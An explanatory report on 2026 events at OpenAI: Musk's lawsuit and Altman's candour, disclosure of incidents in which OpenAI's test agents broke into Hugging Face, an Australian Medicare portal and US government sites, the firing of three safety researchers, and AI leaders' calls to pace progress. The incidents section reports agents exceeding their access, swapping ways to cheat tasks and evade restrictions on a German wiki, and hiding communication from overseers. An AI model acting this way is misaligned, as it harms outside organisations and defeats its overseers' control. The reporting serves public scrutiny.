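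In a recorded deposition, a lawyer asked Murati whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023. She paused for a long time and said, "Not always." The court also released a memo she had written to Altman in September 2022, more than a year before his dismissal. She complained that "constant panic" about projects and people caused chaos, and that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything at once. She gave the memo only to Altman, which suggests she was not building a case against him for the board. The memo is good evidence that she was unhappy with his management early on, but she did not accuse him of dishonesty in it.

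Molo also pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company the foundation oversees, and asked whether he could fire himself. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman eventually answered. The question was partly for show, since boards dismiss chief executives, but a foundation whose chief executive also runs the company will find it hard to get an independent view of his performance.

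### How much eight witnesses prove

Eight people saying the same thing sounds overwhelming. How much it proves depends on whether they learned it separately.

**An illustration with invented numbers.** Suppose you think, before hearing anyone, that the odds are 1 to 10 that a certain chief executive habitually misleads colleagues. That is a probability of about 9%. Each witness who accuses the executive doubles the odds, meaning that such testimony is twice as likely if the charge is true as if it is false. If all eight witnesses are independent, you double the odds eight times:

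2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 256

The odds rise from 1:10 to 256:10, a probability of 96%. If all eight are repeating one person's story, they count as only one witness, so the odds just double to 2:10, a probability of 17%. If the eight draw on three separate sources, the odds become 8:10, a probability of 44%.

The witnesses against Altman are only partly independent of one another. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati's screenshots for his memo, and Toner and McCauley read that memo before they voted, so these four can't count as fully separate sources. But each of them also described conversations with Altman or dealings with him as a director, and the directors knew firsthand that the board had not heard about ChatGPT. Musk's complaint goes back to 2017 and does not rely on the memo, though he was also suing Altman and competing with him. The eight witnesses seem to amount to roughly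 three or four independent sources.

Molo also chose whom to quote. Altman has worked with thousands of people, and a determined lawyer could probably find eight people who distrust almost any chief executive with a career that long. A fairer test would be how many of those in a position to judge think he misled them. Farrow and Marantz came closer to this by interviewing people on both sides, but their hundred sources weren't a random sample either. Claims can also spread widely without good evidence. Many people in the industry repeated rumours about Altman's private life, but when two reporters looked for someone with first-hand evidence, they found nobody.

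Even if someone very probably misleads colleagues, that wouldn't settle whether a particular statement was true. One witness who heard the statement, together with a record of the facts, would be better evidence than seven witnesses who have a low opinion of the speaker.

### The equity answer

When Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, Senator Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, and Altman answered that he had no equity in OpenAI. He later confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest, which came from Y Combinator's investment in OpenAI.

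Altman's statement to the Senate that he had no equity stake was probably true in the strict sense, because someone who owns part of a fund does not own the shares that the fund holds. Tech Brew therefore went too far in writing that he now appears to have had one. But the senator was asking about his financial motives, to which an indirect interest is also relevant, and Altman left out the word "direct", which he has often used since. If he had the Y Combinator stake in mind, he used a technically true answer to mislead, but if the stake was small and he had forgotten it, he made a careless mistake. The stake's size and the date he learned of it would help to show which is more likely.

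A Senate committee could easily prevent this kind of dispute by asking witnesses to list their direct and indirect interests in writing before a hearing and attaching the list to the transcript.

### Investments in OpenAI's business partners

Molo also showed the jury a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported that the holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The three largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs.

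Helion is the most troubling case. Altman owned nearly a third of the company, which has no revenue and was privately valued at $5.4 billion. He testified that he suggested a partnership with Helion to OpenAI's board in late 2022 and vouched for the deal. In 2024, Helion first signed an agreement to supply OpenAI with energy. Altman said that he did not sign it and was "recused from it on both sides", meaning that he took no part in either company's decision. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the two companies were exploring a larger deal.

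Recusal covers only the final decision, and by then Altman had already recommended the deal. The people who negotiated for OpenAI also worked for him and presumably knew that he owned a large part of Helion. The board could have addressed this by asking an outside expert whether OpenAI should buy energy from Helion, which had not yet produced any to sell, and at what price.

Molo said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations for OpenAI's content deal with Reddit in May 2024. Altman's Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public that year, and he had sold them by the end of 2025. Altman replied that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms, and he called this a "standard corporate recusal". Recusal means staying out of a matter, so the term doesn't fit if he was negotiating. By contrast, Molo's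 question about Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was weak. Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, which is unlikely to sway someone with a fortune in the billions.

None of this shows that Altman lied. A conflict of interest that the board knows about and manages isn't deception. Taylor, the chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts and had sent the board a note listing them before it updated its policy. If the note matches the list Molo showed in court, it is better evidence for Altman than a general statement that he was forthright. The public had no such note about his conflicts. In the week Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. A House committee had already asked Altman about OpenAI's conflict policies.

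### Witnesses for Altman

Joshua Achiam testified that in all his direct experience he felt Altman had "been honest with me". Achiam worked for OpenAI, but he was evidently willing to speak up when he disapproved, since he had publicly criticised the company's subpoenas to its critics seven months earlier. His testimony doesn't contradict Murati's complaint that Altman told different people different things, because Altman could have been honest with Achiam and not with others.

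OpenAI's lawyers reminded the jury that the vast majority of staff had signed the 2023 letter asking for Altman's return. They called Musk's strategy "character assassination" and complained in a brief about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". They had a point about the cross-examination, because reading accusations to a witness who disagrees with them gives the jury no evidence that the accusations are true.

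### Musk's own credibility

OpenAI argued that Musk had sued because he could not control OpenAI and wanted to hurt a competitor. Time (2026) quoted its lead lawyer, William Savitt, telling the jury that it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor". PBS reported that Savitt questioned Musk about emails from before OpenAI's founding, in which Musk had discussed whether an ordinary company would be better. Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Savitt also asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to help train its own. Musk called this general practice among AI companies and, when pressed, said, "Partly."

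Altman said that during the 2017 talks, the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and Musk replied that maybe it should pass to his children. Altman also testified that Musk promised his control would be temporary but, as Bloomberg reported, would not sign a contract saying so. This supports OpenAI's view of Musk's motives, and emails from the time also show him seeking initial control. But Musk could have wanted control and still have been right that Altman misled him. A plaintiff's bad motive is a reason to check his evidence more carefully, but it doesn't refute that evidence.

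### The verdict of 18 May

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she adopted their finding and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

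Fortune (2026) reported that Musk legally had three years to bring his claims, and he sued in 2024. OpenAI argued that any harm had happened before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. The jurors therefore had to decide when Musk knew, or should have known, about the conduct he was suing over. He had received the term sheet for the capped-profit company in 2018 and had testified that he became suspicious even earlier, which made it hard for him to argue that he had sued in time.

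The verdict form covered only the deadlines, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Molo had therefore been wrong when he told the jury about Altman in his closing speech, "If you don't believe him, they cannot win." A juror could have thought that Altman was lying about everything and still have found that Musk had waited too long. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had been honest with Musk or anyone else, so OpenAI can fairly say that it won the case, but not that the court cleared him.

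Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". He also wrote that the judge had given out "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who can keep it quiet for a few years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). But such deadlines usually start later when the conduct is successfully hidden. That didn't help Musk because the jury thought he had known about it.

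Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported that by 26 May Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, about competition law. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh said that appeals on this kind of deadline rarely succeed because the rule is usually clear. He said it was "not quite clear whether we ever will get to see" the substantive issues.

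### What the reporters and the lawyers could each find out

Farrow and Marantz could ask about anything, including old events and legal conduct. They heard from people whom no court would have called, and they had time to investigate a rumour and reject it. But they couldn't make anyone hand over a document or answer a question, and their readers have to trust them about what the anonymous sources said. When Molo tried to bring up the article in court, the judge quickly stopped him. She need not have thought it inaccurate, because courts are generally wary of second-hand statements when the other side can't question the people who made them.

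Discovery produced the most solid evidence, because documents don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. It produced the list of Altman's investments without anyone having to persuade him to publish it, and Murati's 2022 memo would probably have stayed private without the lawsuit. But each side looks for documents that help its case, and Musk's lawyers had no reason to show the jury memos in which colleagues praised Altman's candour.

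Cross-examination worked best when the questions were narrow. Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest and Musk admitted that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models, because a false answer to a specific question would have risked perjury. Molo's broad questions about trustworthiness drew only denials, which both an honest person and a liar would have given.

A lawsuit is also an expensive way to learn what a chief executive owns. One of the world's richest people needed two years and a three-week trial to make Altman's list of investments public. If OpenAI sells shares on a stock exchange, American securities law will require it to disclose each year any significant transactions in which its executives have a material interest. Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, were also planning to go public.

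## July to October 2026: OpenAI's undisclosed incidents and fired researchers

In May, jurors heard about things Altman had said as long as nine years earlier. That summer, OpenAI's AI systems had been getting into other people's computers and websites, and the company had to decide whom to tell and when.

The systems were agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, such as by searching the web and running code. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face had already announced the breach, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. By October the public had learned of several more incidents, at least two of which had started before the Hugging Face breach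 became public.

### Four incidents

| Where | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | Who revealed it | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | 19 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 21 July | Altman called it "a significant security incident" |
| German wiki | From 24 May to early July | Weeks before 4 September, according to insiders | Outside researchers, on 4 September | Confirmed it on 5 September and said its disclosure practices "need to expand" |
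| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, by 24 September | Told the agency on 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to patient records |
| Websites of the US Commerce Department, Education Department and SEC | During testing | Not at the time | OpenAI, around 25 September | Altman said disclosure had "not been as fast as we would have liked" |

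The wiki fits this list least well, because anyone could edit it and the agents did not have to break in to post there.

OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach faster than the other incidents. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July and disclosed it two days later. But the agents had gone undetected for more than a week, and Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI had little to gain from staying quiet.

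### How long OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki

Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language site for programmers, into a message board where they swapped ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. In late August, a group of researchers that included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits while searching the web for this sort of activity.

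Accounts differ on how long OpenAI knew about the wiki before the public did. On 4 September Seetharaman and Satter wrote that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago", citing two people familiar with the matter. Five days later Satter and Seetharaman wrote in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the company had kept its agents' activity on such sites quiet "for months". In October Nolan wrote that OpenAI had reportedly known about the wiki for months. The first report is the best evidence because only it attributes the timing to insiders. The public heard about the wiki almost fifteen weeks after the agents started posting there, and OpenAI officials had known for at least the last few of those weeks.

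Somebody at OpenAI may have known much earlier. The technology site tbreak reported that the researchers found visits to the wiki from OpenAI internet addresses on 21 June, nearly eleven weeks before the story broke, and that the activity dropped afterwards. The visits don't contradict the insiders, because an engineer who stops a misbehaving test does not necessarily tell an executive. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date of its first internal report about the wiki.

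The more serious allegation is that people inside OpenAI obstructed an inquiry. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some investigators had wanted to examine a wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI answered, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison called this denial "quite narrow", and it does cover only the lawyers and one incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, wrote that employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. Seetharaman and Satter's own story is milder, mentioning resistance to a wider probe and officials who kept the incident "under wraps". The delay is well supported, but the evidence for any order to stay silent comes from anonymous sources whom OpenAI partly contradicts.

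Willison also couldn't see why OpenAI would hide an incident when the evidence was on public websites. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought of it as hiding. The company said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, and Hugging Face as a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real. AI companies routinely find odd behaviour in their models and write some of it up later as research. That is a reasonable excuse for not announcing the incident immediately, but it doesn't explain why Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, still had not heard from OpenAI on 9 September, after the site's operator had spent hours clearing up the agents' posts.

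### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is much better documented. On 23 November, government minister Katy Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out the dates.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, after another 29 days.

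OpenAI has a fair explanation for the first delay. It didn't know about the incident until it did a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", though it should worry that nobody noticed at the time. The second delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the weakness in a government health agency's server for four weeks before the agency did. The security team may have needed some time to work out what the agent had read, but the weakness it had used was still there when Services Australia checked in mid-September.

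Australia caused some of the remaining delay. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His complaint is fair on the tabled dates, even after subtracting his own government's nine days.

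### What OpenAI told people who asked

The Medicare dates also make one of OpenAI's public statements look worse. By 9 September, several groups of investigators had found traces of the agents on other sites. Satter and Seetharaman reported counts ranging from just over ten to 23, and noted that this behaviour was in some ways closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI did not say how many sites there were, but said that a broader review was under way and that nothing found by then was as serious or extensive as the Hugging Face breach.

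That was probably true, but the statement came four weeks after OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach, and on the same day, American time, that OpenAI emailed Services Australia. A reader would have concluded that the other cases were just stray posts on old wikis. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. The spokesperson may not have known about Australia, and the company had a good reason not to name an agency whose server was still vulnerable. But OpenAI could have said, without naming anyone, that it had found other intrusions and was contacting those affected.

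After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. If it refused after 12 August, it withheld from legislators an incident that its security team already had on file, but in July it may have had little to tell them. Publishing both letters would establish the date.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when, Nolan reported. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, OpenAI had disclosed the incident to a regulator that can require such reports, but not to the public, which has no power to require them.

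### OpenAI starts reporting

On 5 September, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", Satter reported. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting serious incidents, though it conceded that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. The lack of a standard is a decent defence of how OpenAI handled the wiki but a poor one of how it handled Medicare, because security researchers have long had customs for telling an organisation about a vulnerability in its server, and OpenAI eventually followed them.

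On 16 September, OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment. With it came six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The framework is a voluntary commitment, so OpenAI can rewrite it, as Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause.

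Around 25 September OpenAI also revealed that its agents had targeted American government websites. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that they had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the SEC and tried to hack the Education Department's website. OpenAI had not known at the time, according to *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026). One notice concerned a second attempt on the Australian government.

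This was an improvement, because OpenAI was now volunteering cases, some of them embarrassing, that no outsider had found. It was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more, and said that Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had identified, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). But outsiders can't check that ranking without a list of the incidents. Some of the organisations may not want to be named, but OpenAI could still publish, for each one, the three dates that made the Australian case so easy to judge: when the incident happened, when OpenAI found out and when it sent the notice.

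### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September, a week after OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, Altman wrote that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea" (quoted by Koch). Evaluators who could read internal documents and question staff might have found the Medicare record in August.

Three OpenAI researchers later described Altman's statement as a public commitment to give evaluators such access on a continuing basis. In the words Koch quotes, Altman only endorsed the idea, without specifying which evaluators would get access, when, or what they could see. Later that month Brockman also signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. It is too early to say that OpenAI has broken a promise, because it had specified so little about what it would do.

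On 1 October, nineteen days after Altman's statement, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the model-evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The dismissals drew a lot of attention because outside evaluators still depend on employees who will talk to them.

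### The two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers "for violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", and that an internal investigation had confirmed the violations (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The *Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not said publicly what the material was or who received it. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the material concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect.

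Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". The letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so the dispute is mostly about whether they had permission to share.

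OpenAI says the policies were clear. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, the company was making up its internal policies for it "in real time", and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood. Both accounts could be right if, for example, OpenAI had a clear rule against sending out infrastructure diagrams but no rule about what Korbak could tell METR by phone. Anyone with the written policies and the messages could compare their dates to see which rules existed when the messages were sent.

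The accounts conflict most over why OpenAI dismissed Korbak. He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune but did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. One of these accounts leaves out something important, and OpenAI's head of safety, who was in the meeting, could say which.

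Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, he was coordinating this work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it, which they could confirm or deny. The subject was awkward for OpenAI because its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than the one before. Koch points out that OpenAI released Astra two days after its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. The release conflicted with that statement, although OpenAI itself published the finding that Astra was harder to monitor.

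Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email, a reason that has little to do with outside groups. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked them to after she no longer needed it. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. IT tickets and email logs should show whether this is true. If it is, firing her seems very harsh, unless OpenAI found something else.

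The three also denied being the source of an article about Astra in *The Information*. They mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

On 9 October OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. No public evidence settles these claims about motive. Koch, who runs a nonprofit for AI whistleblowers, wrote that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it. That criticism holds only if the information was of the kind OpenAI had agreed to share, which is not yet public.

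The dispute has a precedent from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Riley reported that Aschenbrenner later said he had lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers. So by 2026 OpenAI had known for two years that staff and management could disagree about what safety researchers may share with outsiders.

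### Whether the law protects them

Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". On the facts reported so far, the law probably doesn't treat the fired researchers as whistleblowers, because the reported disclosures went to a private safety group. If Korbak was only doing work OpenAI had assigned him, he wasn't blowing the whistle. His complaint would be that the company dismissed him for doing his job, and employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason.

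The answer could change if one of them had also given a warning inside OpenAI. All three worked on safety, so SB 53 may well cover them. If Balesni had warned a superior that releasing a model nobody could monitor risked a catastrophe, and could show that the warning probably contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. But the letter describes no such warning and presents his conversations with executives as cooperative.

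### Why a lawful dismissal can still silence people

Even if OpenAI was entirely within its rights, the dismissals could deter the remaining staff from conversations that the company would have allowed. The staff know that two of the three fired researchers had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that all three lost their jobs abruptly. They don't know which act the company objected to, so they are likely to be more cautious than the company requires.

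Suppose a researcher wants to ask an outside evaluator about a worrying test result. She thinks there is a 3% chance that OpenAI will later decide the conversation broke a rule and dismiss her, which would cost her $2 million in pay and equity. Her expected cost is then $60,000, while nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. If OpenAI published a rule that plainly permitted the conversation, and her estimate fell to 0.1%, her expected cost would drop to $2,000. The rule would reduce her risk without making OpenAI more lenient towards people who leak secrets.

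Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI may not have intended this, and it has some good reasons to say little. Details could reveal the information it wants to protect, and former employees have a claim to privacy. But these three have published their own accounts and asked for their letter to be circulated widely inside the company.

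The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies they wrote to, could read the investigation file and interview the people involved. It could then say whether each of the three had broken a written rule in force at the time, without publishing what they had shared. If they had, staff would have less reason to fear ordinary contact with evaluators. If not, the committee would have found a problem that OpenAI's management had missed or caused.

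OpenAI also needs a rule for how employees may work with outside safety organisations in future, as the three asked. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) covers AI safety concerns and retaliation, and encourages staff to report behaviour even when they aren't sure it amounts to misconduct. That helps an employee with a complaint, but a researcher preparing for a call with METR needs to know which documents she may show. A workable rule would name someone who has to answer such questions in writing within a day or two, so that the researcher and the company would both have a record if they later disagreed.

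## September to December 2026: How sincere are the leaders' warnings and assurances?

In September 2026, while OpenAI was deciding whom to tell about its agents, the heads of four frontier AI companies publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast. Critics suspected that the companies' warnings about their own product were marketing. Nobody can yet check whether warnings about the future are correct, so much of the argument has been about whether the leaders mean what they say.

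### The petition, the resignation and the essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

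Early in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

A few days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

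1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, particularly China.

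He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest international agreement to reach, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed by lunchtime, and Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026), although the chief scientist of his AI division had signed the petition.

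Some reports said the four companies had endorsed a possible pause, which overstates what they agreed to. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders can't know how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone, so they can't tell whether it has kept this commitment. The company kept releasing models, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded GPT-6 Astra. These releases are consistent with what Altman endorsed, which is a good reason to ask him for a more specific commitment.

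### Warning the public and selling shares

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. Its shares began trading on 19 November after it raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

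Anthropic's share sale was mainly a way to pay for more AI development. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so existing shareholders took out only about $2 billion. It looks odd to warn that a technology could be catastrophic while selling shares in a company that makes it, but Amodei could want to fund more development because he thinks a careful company has to stay in the race, because he wants to win it, or both.

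Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a huge share sale is better evidence of sincerity than agreeing with an essay, but it also postpones the disclosures about executives' business dealings that OpenAI would have to make as a listed company.

### Who thinks the warnings are self-serving

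David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, has repeatedly described the push for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. On 12 September Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that the calls for pacing were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

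The investor Gavin Baker made a milder criticism. He thought Amodei was surely sincere, but that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term" (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*).

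Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, shares the distrust but draws the opposite conclusion to Sacks, that the United States needs federal regulation. He has "zero confidence" that Altman would do the right thing for humanity, and cites OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra despite the difficulty of monitoring it.

### Scott Alexander's three arguments

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives three arguments that the stories about hidden corporate motives are plainly false.

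**Many experts outside the companies are just as worried.** He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers known as the godfathers of AI, have campaigned about the danger since 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

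**The leaders were worried before they had companies to promote.** In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a conversation about the risks of superintelligence. The transcript is 62 pages long. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety.

**Such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".** Some evidence supports this. Olson reported that global markets dipped on the Monday after the essay, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. A company that only wanted more customers would hardly encourage people to support him.

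The first two arguments are strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell AI. The survey of experts is slightly weaker evidence than Alexander suggests, because he gives no matching figure for company staff, so it can't show that outsiders are *just as* worried. The third argument is weaker, because legislators were already demanding action by September 2026, and Berkowitz thought that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, the warnings could have been good strategy even if they frightened investors for a few days.

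None of this refutes Baker, who already believes Amodei is sincere. A doctor who owns a pharmacy may honestly believe in the drugs he prescribes, but a patient would still be wise to get a second opinion. Amodei's views in 2013 are also weak evidence of whether the rules he wants in 2026 would favour Anthropic.

The proposed rules are better evidence on that point. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and AI companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the reverse, as OpenAI had when it sought protection from state laws in 2025. But a company worth over a trillion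 dollars can afford audits that a small rival can't. If the rules slow everyone equally, Anthropic and OpenAI would also keep their lead, whereas a limit on only the most advanced models would let others catch up.

### Did Anthropic slow down?

Sacks had proposed a fair test, since a company that slows down alone gains no regulatory advantage. Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Anthropic had also started working with embedded evaluators. After training each model that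 advances the frontier, it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using that model to help improve its successors.

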